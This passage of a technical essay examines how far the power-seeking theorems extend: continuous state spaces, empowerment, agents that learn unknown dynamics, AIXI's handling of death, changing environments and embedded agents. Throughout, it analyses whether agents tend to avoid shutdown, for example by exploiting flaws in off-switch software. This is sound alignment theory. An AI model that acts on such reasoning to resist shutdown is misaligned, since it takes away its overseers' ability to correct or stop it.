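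$$\mathbb{P}(V_D>V_{D'})\ \ge\ \mathbb{P}(V_{D'}>V_D).$$

The proof is the same as for finite sets, except that the partner goals match the original goals in total probability instead of in number. This step does not require finitely many states. On the track, reversing the stretch from 1 m to 4 m leaves the distribution with metre marks unchanged and places the near section inside the far one, so the inequality applies.

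A version that works without a distribution allows only swaps that preserve length, so a 1 cm track no longer contains a copy of a 1 m track. Any bounded reward function on the robot's track, however irregular, can be cut into three 1 m pieces and rearranged in six ways. Unless two pieces tie for best, the best piece lands in the far section, which holds two of the three pieces, in four of the six arrangements. Like the original theorems, this claim holds for every reward function and counts a finite set of rearrangements.

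But the result still depends on the choice of measure. If the pieces take up equal heights in the camera's picture, the best piece is in the near section in four arrangements out of six. Physics suggests using volume in the space of positions and momenta, which does not depend on anyone's instruments and which frictionless mechanical motion preserves. This volume is a natural measure of how much room the dynamics leave an agent, but that is no evidence that people or training processes would produce goals that value equal volumes equally.

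If movements have errors, the swap must also map each plan's errors onto another plan's errors. If a robot stops less accurately in the far section, the symmetry fails even when the pieces have equal lengths, much as it did with irregular probabilities in finite environments.

### Empowerment on a continuous track

Empowerment is the amount of information an agent's actions can transmit to its later sensor readings. In a continuous state space, the noise determines how finely this measure distinguishes outcomes. Tobias Jung, Daniel Polani and Peter Stone computed empowerment for continuous control problems in 2011.

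With perfect control and a perfect sensor, empowerment on any stretch of track is infinite, because the agent could encode an unlimited message in the digits of its position. Noise makes it finite. If the sensor's error is spread evenly over a width w, and the track's length L is a whole multiple of w, then the empowerment of one exact movement is

$$\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{L}{w}\right)\ \text{bits}.$$

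If each reading can be off by up to 5 cm either way, w is 0.1 m. On the near section, the agent can pick 11 positions 10 cm apart whose readings never overlap, which gives log₂ 11 = 3.46 bits. On the far section it can pick 21, which gives 4.39 bits.

If the sensor is ten times more precise, the values rise to 6.66 and 7.65 bits. As the noise shrinks, both grow without limit, but their difference approaches 1 bit because the far section is twice as long. POWER under IID reward loses this distinction because it approaches the same maximum in both sections.

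Relabelling positions does not change empowerment, because the same relabelling applies to the noise. The robot with the camera can still get a different answer from the robot with the tape. If the camera robot's error has the same width everywhere in the picture, equal to a tenth of the near section's height in the picture, the near section has 3.46 bits of empowerment and the far section has log₂ 6 = 2.58. The difference now comes from how precisely each robot senses its position, which engineers can measure, not from how a modeller divides the track.

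Empowerment still ignores goals, as it did with the useless switches, so it cannot replace a theorem about most reward functions.

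## Agents that do not know how their environment works

In every example so far, the agent knew the rules of its environment, as the theorems require. It knew the possible effects of each action and their odds, though it might not know which door led to the kitchen. A robot on its first day in a new building has to learn the rules, and it may never learn some of them.

### POWER relative to what an agent can find

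POWER assumes that the agent follows the best policy. In a lottery, some policy picks the winning ticket, so every ticket buyer counts as able to win. Turner and colleagues raise this problem in an appendix to their 2021 paper and build an MDP based on it.

The agent's number of possible actions is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. From the start state, half of the actions lead to a left room and half to a right room. In the left room, half lead to end state x₁ and half to x₂. In the right room, one action leads to x₃, another to x₄, and all the rest to x₅. An agent that begins with no information and tries actions at random in a simulator will soon know how to reach x₁, x₂ and x₅, but it will almost certainly never find x₃ or x₄.

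Turner and colleagues therefore replace the optimal policy with a function, pol, which takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns the best policy the agent knows about. POWER relative to pol is

$$\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\lim_{\gamma^*\to\gamma}(1-\gamma^*)\,V_R^{\text{pol}(R,\gamma)}(s',\gamma^*)\Big],$$

where s′ is the state that follows the policy's first action in s, and the average runs over reward functions and over any chance in that first step. The limit keeps the formula defined at γ = 1. The value V comes from the true transition probabilities, so the formula measures what the agent would get, not what it expects to get. If pol always returns an optimal policy, the result is ordinary POWER.

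With uniform IID reward and γ = 1, the agent's POWER at the start rises as it learns.

| What the agent knows | End states it can choose among | POWER at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | None | 1/2 |
| Everything except how to reach x₃ and x₄ | 3 | 3/4 |
| Everything | 5 | 5/6 |

For an ideal agent, the right room has POWER 3/4 and the left room 2/3, and the theorems favour the right room for most reward distributions. For the agent in the middle row, the left room still has 2/3, but the right room has only 1/2, because x₅ is the only end state there that the agent can reach on purpose. The ranking is therefore reversed, and this agent gains more by going left.

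The order can reverse in a smaller version. Suppose there are only 1,000 actions, and the agent samples them at random in the right room until training ends, remembering whatever it finds.

| Random tries in the right room | POWER of the right room for this agent | POWER of the left room |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 500 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 5,000 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The right room overtakes the left after about 880 tries. With the original number of actions, no feasible amount of training would get there.

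One defence of the theorems is that an agent doesn't have to be optimal to see that most goals go better if it keeps running. This is convincing when the larger set of options is easy to find, as in the Pac-Man position from earlier, where any player that has met a ghost a few times knows enough to turn away. It is less convincing when avoiding shutdown takes a long and unusual sequence of actions, such as finding a flaw in the software that controls the off switch. The extra options are then like x₃ and x₄. They are included in the theorems' counts, but whether they affect behaviour depends on the agent's ability to search.

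Turner and colleagues define this version of POWER and give an example, but state no theorem about it. The original theorems still apply to the environment that remains after a modeller deletes every action the agent has not discovered. In the example, the left room's two known end states then contain a copy of the right room's one known end state. But this requires the modeller to know what the agent will have discovered.

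### Unknown rules as a hidden variable

POWER relative to pol is calculated from the true rules of the environment, which the agent may not know. Predicting what the agent will choose requires its beliefs about the rules. The standard model for this is the Bayes-adaptive MDP, which treats the rules as a hidden part of the state. The agent starts with a list of possible sets of rules and a probability for each. It always observes the rest of the state, and each transition it sees gives it evidence about which set of rules applies. The model assumes that the rules never change, so environments whose rules do change need separate treatment.

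This is a special kind of POMDP, so the earlier approach of counting visits to hidden states still works. Write w(θ) for the agent's prior probability of rulebook θ. The expected visits under a plan π are the average over rulebooks,

$$\bar f^{\,\pi}(\gamma)=\sum_\theta w(\theta)\,f_\theta^{\,\pi}(\gamma),$$

and the plan's value is still $\bar f^{\,\pi}(\gamma)\cdot r$. If the agent acts for a limited number of steps and the list of rulebooks is finite, Theorem A.13 applies to these averaged vectors. The true rulebook appears nowhere in the formula, except as one candidate among others. The symmetry that the theorems require must therefore hold in the agent's beliefs, and a symmetry in the world is neither necessary nor sufficient.

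Suppose that going left leads to a dead end and going right leads to a hall with a door at the back. The agent assigns probability w to the door opening onto a garden and probability 1 − w to it being painted on the wall. If the agent goes right, it can stay in the hall or try the door. Trying the door takes it to the garden if the door is real and leaves it in the hall if not. The agent cares only about the long run, so it loses nothing by trying. (At lower discount rates it would lose time, as it did by looking at the hidden coin.) Under uniform IID reward, going right is optimal for a fraction 1/2 + w/6 of reward functions.

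| Belief that the door opens (w) | Share of reward functions that favour right | What the hall is worth to this agent, if the door is real | The same, if the door is painted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0.1 | 51.7% | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.9 | 65% | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The last two columns give POWER relative to the agent's own policy, assuming it tries the door only if it prefers the garden and thinks the door might open.

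In the first row, a skewed prior removes the tendency. If the door is real, this is the four-state graph again, so the original theorems apply and two thirds of goals favour going right. But the agent is certain that the door is fake, so it sees only one place to reach on each side. It therefore goes left under half of all goals, and when it does, it never finds out that the door was real.

The last row shows that a skewed prior can create the tendency. If the door is painted, the two sides of the world are exact copies, so no theorem about the true environment favours either. The agent still goes right for 65% of goals, because it believes it might reach the garden. A claim about orbits depends on this belief only through whether w is above or below 1/2. Of the six ways to assign the rewards 1, 0.5 and 0 to the dead end, the hall and the garden, four favour going right if w is above 1/2,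 and three do if it is below.

An agent's ignorance of its environment can cause the same problems as real randomness. An agent that believes there is a 10% chance of a pit on the path to the right faces the same lotteries as the earlier agent, which had a real 10% risk of falling in. It therefore makes the same choices, even if there is no pit.

Learning can also make an agent's beliefs asymmetric where the world is symmetric. Suppose two identical doors always open, and the agent begins by treating every probability of opening as equally likely for each. After ten successful tries of one door and three of the other, Bayes' rule gives probabilities of 11/12 and 4/5 that the next try will succeed. The agent no longer treats the doors as identical, because it has used one more than the other. Ignorance can also create a symmetry that the world lacks. An agent that knows nothing about two unexplored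 wings of a building may treat them as exactly alike until it surveys them, even if one is much larger.

The orbit argument removed the need to specify a distribution over goals. But an agent that does not know how its environment works needs a distribution over the possible dynamics, and that argument does not help specify one, because permuting rewards does not change the agent's beliefs.

### Learning algorithms

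Most learning algorithms in use keep no explicit list of the possible rules of their environment. Turner and Tadepalli treat them as procedures that take a reward function and return a policy, possibly chosen at random. The counting argument applies to any procedure that is retargetable, meaning that some permutation of the rewards always moves its choice from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger. The argument doesn't require working out what the procedure does for any particular reward function.

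Turner and Tadepalli's simplest learner has 100 trials to choose among five actions, each with a fixed reward. On most trials it takes the action with the highest estimated reward, and with probability ε it explores another one. Trying an action once reveals its exact reward. They prove that, in every orbit, the learner ends up preferring one of the last four actions at least four times as often as the first.

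Their proof uses a lower bound on the probability that the learner finds the best action in T trials, 1 − (1 − ε/4)ᵀ, and treats this probability as nearly 1. For 100 trials, the bound is 92% if ε is 0.1 but only 22% if ε is 0.01. A simpler argument removes the dependence on ε if the learner starts with equal estimates and breaks ties at random, because it then treats all five actions alike. If it picks the first action more than half the time under some rewards, then swapping the first action's reward with the third's makes it pick the third more than half the time. The same holds for the second, fourth and fifth actions, which gives the four partners. So the learner has to find each action equally easily, but it doesn't have to be good at finding the best one.

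In most environments, some goals in an orbit are much harder to learn than others. Turner and Tadepalli give an example in which an agent gets a reward of 1 in the first state of a video game and 0 elsewhere. Any reasonable algorithm learns to stay there. If that reward is swapped with the reward of the game's final state, the new goal is in the same orbit, but the algorithm has to finish the game to get any reward, which most algorithms cannot do.

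Turner and Tadepalli give a more detailed example using the video game Montezuma's Revenge. When goals are weights on the items in the agent's final inventory, an ideal agent tends to leave the first room, which holds only a key. They consider what happens when a learning algorithm replaces this agent.

Their weak learner is DQN, a 2015 algorithm that learns to play Atari games from the screen. It scores zero in this game in published results, so they infer that it never picks up even the first key. Until it picks up that key, its training signal is zero at every step, whatever the weights. DQN therefore learns the same behaviour for all 24 orderings of four distinct weights and stays in the first room, although most of the available inventories lie outside it.

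The strong learner is Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm that solved the game by returning to promising states it had already reached and exploring from there. Turner and Tadepalli expect it to discover most of the level even when reward is rare, so changing the weights would change which items it collects. They also imagine a learner of intermediate ability, which can explore only three more rooms and finds a sword there. They argue that swapping the weights of the key and the sword would draw this learner out of the first room. But their list of its possible inventories includes one with both a sword and a key, which is worth more than a key alone for any positive weights. If this learner obtains the best inventory it knows of, it leaves the first room under all such weights, with or without the swap.

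They didn't train any of these algorithms on the weighted goals. The inference about DQN is fairly secure, because the game's normal score is also zero until the agent gets the first key, so training would have looked the same. The claim about Go-Explore is an expectation based on its success with the normal score.

They conclude from this contrast that better learning algorithms will tend to be more retargetable, and so more likely to choose from larger sets of options. This suggests that a weak learner's behaviour depends on which outcomes are easy to find by chance, and that the number of options becomes the main influence only as search improves. On this view, the absence of power-seeking in a weak system is poor evidence that a stronger one trained in the same way won't seek power.

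Turner and Tadepalli also conjecture that if a sequence of procedures converges to one with a power-seeking tendency, then under mild conditions the procedures will show the tendency after some finite time. For example, value iteration, which improves its estimates of state values step by step, eventually finds an optimal policy. The conjecture is easy to confirm for a single orbit without ties, because the orbit has finitely many members and a small enough error changes none of the comparisons. The time needed depends on how close the closest comparison is, so no single time works for every orbit. The conditions would also have to deal with ties, because if the final procedure ranks two options equally, each earlier one may still favor the smaller set.

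### Universal learners and death

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate. It gives simpler environments more weight and maximises expected reward under the mixture. No computer can run AIXI, but researchers can use it to prove theorems about an agent that begins with almost no assumptions about its world.

The probabilities that AIXI gives to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die, meaning that it will receive no further observations and take no further actions. They prove that an agent that maximises expected reward behaves exactly as if death were a terminal state with reward 0 for ever. This is because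 the missing probability, like a reward of 0, adds nothing to an option's expected reward.

Because death is always worth 0, shifting every other reward by a constant can change whether an agent avoids shutdown. Suppose an agent that knows its environment gets 0.6 per step while alive. It avoids death. If 1 is subtracted from every reward it can receive while alive, it gets −0.4 per step, and death becomes its best option. Martin and colleagues prove the general result. An agent that knows its environment never takes an action that leads to certain death if its rewards are non-negative and it has an alternative of positive value. If its rewards are negative, it always takes such an action when one is available.

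In a finite MDP, shutdown is one state among many, and a permutation can give it the reward of any other state. Subtracting 1 from the reward of every state changes nothing, because the shutdown state's reward falls with the others. In this model, the shutdown state's reward is fixed, so permutations cannot change it. The share of goals that favour survival therefore depends on the range of the rewards.

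| How the model draws rewards | 1 way to live | 2 ways to live | 10 ways to live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death has its own random reward, as in the 2021 theorems | 50% | 67% | 91% |
| Death is worth 0, other rewards uniform from 0 to 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Death is worth 0, other rewards uniform from −1 to 1 | 50% | 75% | 99.9% |
| Death is worth 0, other rewards uniform from −1 to 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

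Having more ways to live helps only in the first and third rows. In the other two, the sign of the rewards determines the result, regardless of the environment's structure.

AIXI does not know its environment. Martin and colleagues find that as it survives, it becomes more confident that its environment is safe, and its estimated probability of death on the path it actually follows approaches 0, whatever the true probability.

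Suppose an agent considers two rulebooks equally likely, one in which its world is harmless and one in which its world kills it with probability 10% at every step. If it survives 10 steps, it gives the dangerous rulebook a probability of 26%, so it puts the risk of dying at the next step at 2.6%. After 50 steps, it puts that risk at 0.05%. If the world really is dangerous, only about one agent in 200 lives that long. The others can't learn from their deaths, and the survivor is as confident that it is safe as an agent that has spent 50 steps in the harmless world.

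AIXI's estimate of the risk of death falls only for actions it takes, so it may continue to believe that an action it has never taken would kill it. A long-lived agent would therefore be wary of unfamiliar actions but would see little reason to guard against a danger that has been present from the start. If its operators could switch it off at any moment without warning, and had not yet done so, it would come to treat that possibility as negligible. The power-seeking theorems, by contrast, would predict that most goals lead it to prevent the shutdown if it could.

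### Exploration that ends in destruction

An agent that maximises expected reward under its beliefs may stop exploring. Suppose it lives in a hall worth 0.6 per step, and the hall has a lever that it has never pulled. The agent believes the lever will either move it permanently to a place worth 1 per step or destroy it, which is worth 0 from then on. It can find out which only by pulling the lever. If it cares only about long-run reward, it pulls the lever when it gives the better outcome a probability above 0.6. Otherwise it never pulls the lever and never learns whether it leads to the better place.

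Theorists therefore study a stronger guarantee called asymptotic optimality, which requires an agent's performance to approach the best possible from its position in every environment of a given class. An agent that never pulls the lever fails to meet it, because it stays at 0.6 in a world where it could have had 1. An agent has to pull the lever to meet the guarantee in both worlds, but doing so destroys it in one of them.

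*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves a general version of this. It first shows that asymptotically optimal agents must try everything infinitely often, so every event such an agent could conceivably cause either happens or becomes inaccessible. Applied to the agent's own destruction, this means that the agent eventually either destroys itself or becomes unable to, which the paper calls being incapacitated. The word does not always fit, since a chess program can be unable to destroy itself and still play chess normally. The theorem assumes that the environment never offers the agent near-maximal reward forever, because an agent that could count on such reward would have no reason to keep exploring.

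If an agent knows the rules of its environment, most goals favour avoiding destruction, provided the agent has other lasting options. An agent that does not know the rules, but is certain to learn everything that matters, loses those options by trying to find out what they are. The two agents are optimal in different senses. Asymptotic optimality, which applies to the second, compares the agent with the best policy from its current position. After the agent's destruction every policy does equally well, so a destroyed agent still meets the definition.

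The guarantee is very demanding, and practical learners don't provide it. They explore for a limited time, often in simulators where a fatal mistake only means a restart, and their designers rule out many dangers in advance. The result matters for them mainly as a limit on what any design can achieve. If untried actions can be fatal and nothing in the agent's experience distinguishes the fatal ones, no agent can both preserve its options and be sure of finding the best one.

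### What competence implies about knowledge

Other work suggests that the assumption of known dynamics may be less restrictive than it seems. *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) addresses fully observed MDPs, and *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav, 2026) extends its result to agents that see only part of the state. The second paper shows that an agent that is optimal for a sufficiently rich class of goals must implicitly encode a model that predicts what it will observe. Its method relies on resets, which return the environment to an earlier situation so that an investigator can recreate a history and test the agent on it repeatedly. The resets need not be exact. Accepting beliefs about the state that are close to the original one adds a small, bounded error and greatly reduces the number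 of tests.

If an agent is that capable, assuming that it knows the dynamics adds little, because having that ability implies having the knowledge. In the terms of Turner and colleagues, if the function pol returned an optimal policy for every goal in a rich enough class, it would have to contain the information it lacks in the middle row of the first table.

The power-seeking theorems, however, are about how many agents, each with a single goal, would choose a given action. Such an agent needs very little knowledge. If the hall is the best place for its goal, going right and staying there is optimal, whether or not the agent knows what lies behind the door. The world-model theorems are about one agent that does well at many goals, so they don't show that each of these single-goal agents understands its environment.

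The theorems also do not explain how an agent becomes so capable, and a learner that never finds x₃ is not optimal for goals that reward x₃. The conclusion holds only to the extent that the agent is competent. An agent could predict its ordinary surroundings very well without knowing what would happen if it interfered with its own off switch, as long as no goal on which it performs well requires that knowledge.

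The extension to POMDPs shows only that the agent must encode a model of its observations. This matters for shutdown because, as the webcam and the blind agent showed, goals about observations and goals about the world can favour different actions. Resets also undo whatever happened before them. An agent that has learned in an environment with resets may know exactly which actions end an episode, but it has only experienced endings that a reset reversed. Whether it would treat a permanent shutdown in the same way depends on how its knowledge generalises, which neither the world-model theorems nor the power-seeking theorems address.

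## Environments that change or grow, and agents that are part of them

The learners in the previous section had to discover the rules of their environment, but those rules were fixed. In practice, rules change when harbours silt up, companies replace their software, or engineers rewrite the agent itself. The theorems assume that the rules, the list of states and the agent all stay the same.

### Memory and seasons

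Some kinds of change only require a larger model. For example, if an environment depends on the last n states, Turner's conversion treats each sequence of n states as a single state. With ten places and a memory of three steps, the larger model has at most 1,000 states. In the four-state graph with a memory of two steps, an agent that stays in the hall soon reaches the state "hall, then hall" and remains there, so the results about lasting options still apply. They would not apply if the state included a log of every past action, because no state would ever repeat.

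The conversion adds goals. Suppose the agent can also walk back from the garden to the hall. If rewards depend only on the agent's current place, alternating between the two is never the single best plan. If they depend on pairs of successive places, alternating is the single best plan for some goals, and the share of uniform IID reward functions that favour going right at γ near 1 rises from 67% to 73%.

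A modeller can handle repeating seasons by adding the season to the state. Suppose an agent must immediately choose a permanent home, either a house in town or a herder's life in the east valley or the west valley. Summer and winter alternate, one step each. Herders move between high and low pastures because snow closes the high ones in winter and floods cover the low ones in summer. An agent that sets out for the east valley arrives at the high or low pasture depending on the season, so where it goes next depends on the season as well as its present place. Six places and two seasons make 12 states with fixed dynamics.

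In the larger model, an agent in the house spends half its time in "house, summer" and half in "house, winter". A herder in the east valley spends half its time in "high pasture, summer" and half in "low pasture, winter". Swapping the two summer states, and also the two winter states, turns the first option into the second. The same works for the west valley, so herding contains two copies of living in town. By Theorem A.13, herding is at least as good as living in town for at least two thirds of every orbit.

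This assumes that a goal can value the same place differently in summer and winter. If each place has the same reward all year, the house is worth its own reward, and a valley is worth the average of its two pastures' rewards. This is the same as the earlier choice between a sure outcome and two gambles, except that seasons replace chance, so the house is again better in 64 of the 120 assignments of the rewards 10, 9, 7, 1 and 0.

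The swap fails here because it exchanges the house with one pasture in summer and with another in winter. Suppose a goal assigns a reward of 10 to the house all year, 1 to the east high pasture and 0 to the low one. After the swap, the house is worth 1 in summer and 0 in winter, so the new goal changes with the season. Turner and Tadepalli let a modeller restrict the set of goals and count only the members of an orbit inside that set, but then the swaps they rely on must keep goals inside the set. For goals that never change, the same swap of places has to work at every date. This would be possible if the east valley had a hut where the agent could stay all year, because the house and the hut could be swapped in both seasons.

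| Model | Share of goals that favour leaving town, under uniform IID reward | Holds for most goals in every orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Goals can depend on the season | 67% | Yes |
| Goals never change | 62% | No |
| Goals never change, and there is a hut | 70% | Yes |

Seasons also complicate shutdown. Because the season changes at every step, the larger model has no 1-cycles, so Corollary 6.14 no longer applies, even to a dead end. Theorem 6.13 can replace it if shutdown consists of two states, "off in summer" and "off in winter". But a modeller could reasonably use a single terminal state, since seasons may make no difference to a machine that is off. Shutdown then leads to one state with certainty, while each way of living is an even mixture of two states. With two ways to live, and goals that can depend on the season, the same 64 of 120 assignments favour shutdown.

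### Change that never reverses

If the rules change permanently, the modeller has to add the time step to the state. This causes no trouble if the process has a last step, because the model stays finite and each step can have its own rules. The decision trees in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* also allow the rules to change over time, since every point in a tree occurs only once.

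If the process never ends, the number of states becomes infinite, which brings the difficulties described earlier. States also never recur, because an agent spends at most one step in any combination of place and date. Its long-run share of time in each state is therefore zero, so every RSD is a vector of zeros and there is nothing to compare using Theorem 6.13.

Assuming that inputs repeat exactly is an idealisation, even where the rules never change. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a mathematical account of AIXI, describes an agent with a video camera that lives for 2³² steps, or about 136 years at one step per second. Each step has 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible combinations of input and output, so the agent's life is far too short for it to make use of identical repeated inputs.

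One solution is to leave dates out of the goal and count visits to places. Let $P^\pi_t(x)$ be the probability that plan π puts the agent in place x at date t. If each place has a reward that never changes, the plan's value is

$$V^\pi_r=\sum_x\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t P^\pi_t(x)\Big)\,r(x).$$

The rules that produce these probabilities can differ at every date. If the numbers of places and actions are finite, Theorem A.13 applies directly, as it does to POMDPs with a time limit, though nobody appears to have published this version.

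The symmetry condition still applies. At a single discount rate, only the totals in the brackets have to match, but for one swap to work at every discount rate, the probabilities have to match at every date. This is because two polynomials in γ that are equal throughout a range have equal coefficients.

Leaving dates out also removes most of the orbit. With four places and ten dates, a goal that gives each place a different, unchanging reward has about 4.7 × 10²¹ permutations if swaps can mix dates, but only 24 of them are constant over time.

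A known schedule of changes can reverse which action most reward functions favour. Suppose that, at date 10, builders open five rooms off the dead end in the four-state graph, and the agent can settle in any of them. For γ near 1, the left side then has six lasting options and the right side has two, so three quarters of IID reward functions favour left. In a model that leaves out the new rooms, two thirds favour right. At γ = 0.5, rewards from date 10 onwards carry less than 0.1% of the total weight, so the new rooms hardly matter.

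If the environment never stops changing, the share of time an agent spends in a place may never settle to a long-run value. For example, if a herder spends every other season in the high pasture and each season lasts ten times as long as the one before, the herder's share of time there keeps swinging between about 1/11 and 10/11. If the changes eventually stop, the 2021 results about lasting options apply to the final rules, starting from the agent's position at that point.

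### Options that nobody has listed

In the last example, the modeller knew about the five new rooms. In an open-ended world, options appear that no model included. The theorems cannot handle this because a permutation needs a complete list of the items it rearranges. The rewards of the original four states can be arranged in at most 24 ways, and adding the five rooms raises that maximum to 362,880. A goal defined on the original four states also does not determine the rewards of the new rooms.

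The table shows how much this matters. It assumes uniform IID rewards for the original states and γ near 1.

| How goals value the five new rooms | Favour right | Favour left | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| At nothing, or the same as the dead end | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| The same as the garden | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Each at its own independent random value | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |

Every row gives the same result for the original graph. The rows differ only in how they extend a goal to things its designers never considered, and no theorem about the original graph determines that extension.

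Turner and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they "expect the key conclusions to generalize" beyond finite MDPs. They also suggested that more complex environments probably have stronger power-seeking incentives, because there are often many ways for power-seeking to be optimal and few ways for it not to be. Both claims are conjectures. The second is plausible if only an agent that stays active can reach the added complexity, and if goals distinguish between the additions. In the table, the additions lie beyond the dead end, and they weaken or reverse the tendency to go right whenever goals value them for their own sake.

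A comment on *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* suggests a different argument that does not need a distribution over goals. An agent with a single goal might still seek power because it is uncertain about the future. Money, for example, helps people deal with unforeseen circumstances.

Suppose an agent with a known goal can shut down, which is worth 0.6, or enter a hall worth 0.5. It believes that a new room will open off the hall with probability p, and that the room is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1. The agent can stay in the hall if the room is worth less, so entering the hall is worth 0.625 on average if a room opens. Overall, entering is worth 0.5 + 0.125p, which is better than shutting down if p is above 0.8. If two such rooms are certain to open, entering is worth about 0.71.

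This argument uses no orbits or symmetry, but it depends on the agent's beliefs. The agent must expect new options to appear if it stays active but not if it shuts down, and it must be able to refuse them. If it had to move into the new room regardless of the room's value, the average would stay at 0.5 and the advantage would disappear. Nobody appears to have developed the idea into a theorem.

### Continual learning and the big world

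Researchers in continual reinforcement learning have defined environments in which an agent never finishes learning. In *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020) classify such problems by which parts of the environment change and what drives the change. They model the environment as a POMDP whose components, including the state space, can vary with time.

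*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines an environment without using states, as a function that takes the history so far and the agent's next action and returns a probability for each possible observation. It also uses a reference set of simple agents, such as a neural network with each possible setting of its weights. An agent stops learning if, from some point on, it behaves like one fixed member of that set. A problem is continual if none of the best agents ever stops learning.

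Their example is a grid world with a 0.1% chance at each step of switching to another of several MDPs, which have the same positions but different walls and rewards. The agent sees only its position, and each MDP has a different best policy, so no fixed policy stays optimal. Abel and colleagues compared two versions of Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, in 250 runs with ten MDPs. The version that kept adjusting its estimates at a constant rate did better than the one whose rate fell to zero.

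The rule governing the changes in this environment is fixed, so a modeller can treat the active MDP as a hidden state. This gives an ordinary POMDP, so the finite-horizon argument for POMDPs applies. The switches matter for the long-run results because they can undo otherwise irreversible choices. Suppose that each step brings a 0.1% chance that a switch opens a way out of the dead end in the four-state graph. By the same calculation as for the 1 in 1,000 risk of falling into the dead end, when γ = 0.999, about half of a trapped agent's discounted future comes after its release. Nearly all of it does when γ is close enough to 1, so the state is no longer a dead end for an agent that cares only about the long run.

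Abel and colleagues prove that in a continual problem no member of the reference set is optimal. This affects POWER, which Turner and colleagues calculate using the best fixed policy. If a modeller treats positions as states in the switching grid, the best fixed policy does worse than an agent that uses its history, so POWER comes out too low. But whether a problem counts as continual depends on the reference set, and Abel and colleagues also prove that, except in a special case, the same problem is no longer continual under some other reference set.

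Their definition fixes the possible actions and observations in advance, even if the world behind them changes. If both sets are finite and the process has a last step, there are finitely many observation histories, and the webcam argument applies to goals about those histories. Open-endedness is therefore an obstacle mainly for goals about the world itself, where new things can appear that the goal doesn't cover.

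According to *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025), Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's big world hypothesis is that the world is bigger than the agent, so the agent may lack the capacity to learn the best fixed solution and should keep adapting an approximate one. If this is right, no real agent can find the optimal policies in the theorems, and POWER relative to the policies an agent can find is more relevant.

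Recent papers on continual learning study plasticity, a quantity related to power, but they do not study which actions most goals favour. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines plasticity as the amount of information that flows from an agent's observations into its actions. Empowerment measures the flow in the opposite direction. An agent that sees a fair coin toss and copies the result into its next move has one bit of plasticity in that step. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) derives an equation for optimising plasticity step by step and tests it in a benchmark and two larger environments.

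The theory motivating that paper is that a robust continual learner must keep both quantities above critical thresholds. If this were true for most goals, both control and openness to outside influence would be instrumentally useful, which would complicate the usual picture of an agent that resists correction. But neither quantity is defined in terms of goals, so a theorem about most goals would need a further argument.

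### Agents that their environment can alter

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares the standard model of an agent to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen, presses buttons and never has to think of themselves as an object inside the game. An embedded agent is part of the environment it acts on. It has no clearly bounded inputs and outputs, is smaller than its world, can reason about and modify itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything else.

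Some changes to an agent fit easily into an MDP. If a robot's arm can break, the modeller adds the arm's condition to the state, and the same commands then have different effects. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) has a more detailed model, in which an agent's capacities for sensing, computing and acting can change over time and be under the agent's control. In its equations, the agent's memory and policy depend on their earlier values, the latest observation, the agent's actions and its computing capacity. A technician's direct edit to the memory fits these equations only if the modeller counts it as an observation or a change in capacity.

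Editing the agent's policy causes a deeper problem, because the theorems assume the agent chooses its policy freely. Suppose an agent in the hall can stay there or move to the garden, and operators replace its program before it decides. The table shows how well the original goal is then met on average, with uniform IID reward and γ near 1.

| What the new program does | Average reward for the original goal |
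|---|---|
| Pursues the same goal | 2/3 |
| Pursues an unrelated goal, or chooses at random | 1/2 |
| Pursues the opposite goal | 1/3 |

The hall, the door and the garden are the same in every row. The hall's POWER is 2/3 if POWER measures what the machine could do, but the original goal gets that much only if the new program serves that goal. The modeller therefore has to decide whose options to count.

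If the state includes the agent's program and any random choices the program makes, the state determines how the agent will act, and the agent has nothing left to choose. Each state then has a single visit distribution, so POWER under uniform IID reward is exactly 1/2 everywhere, at every discount rate. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction formally. Its separate models of the environment and the agent each take an outside input, while its joint model of the two takes none. The joint model can predict what the agent will do, but it does not represent alternatives from which to pick the best.

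Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty with the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own source code, and it searches for proofs about what would happen if it took each bill. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that doing so leads to more money, and otherwise it takes the $10.

Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If the agent found a proof of P, it would take the $5, which would make the first half of P true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take the $10, and an if-then statement with a false condition is true. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. An agent that searches for long enough therefore finds the proof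 and takes the $5.

Ordinary conditional probability also fails here. If the agent is certain that it will not take the $10, its expected value conditional on taking it is undefined, because the calculation divides zero by zero. The power-seeking theorems compare the value of the action an agent takes with the value of the action it rejects. For an agent outside its environment, the transition probabilities determine both values. For an embedded agent, there is no agreed definition of the rejected action's value, so the question of what most goals favour does not yet have a precise meaning.

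### Copies and shutdown

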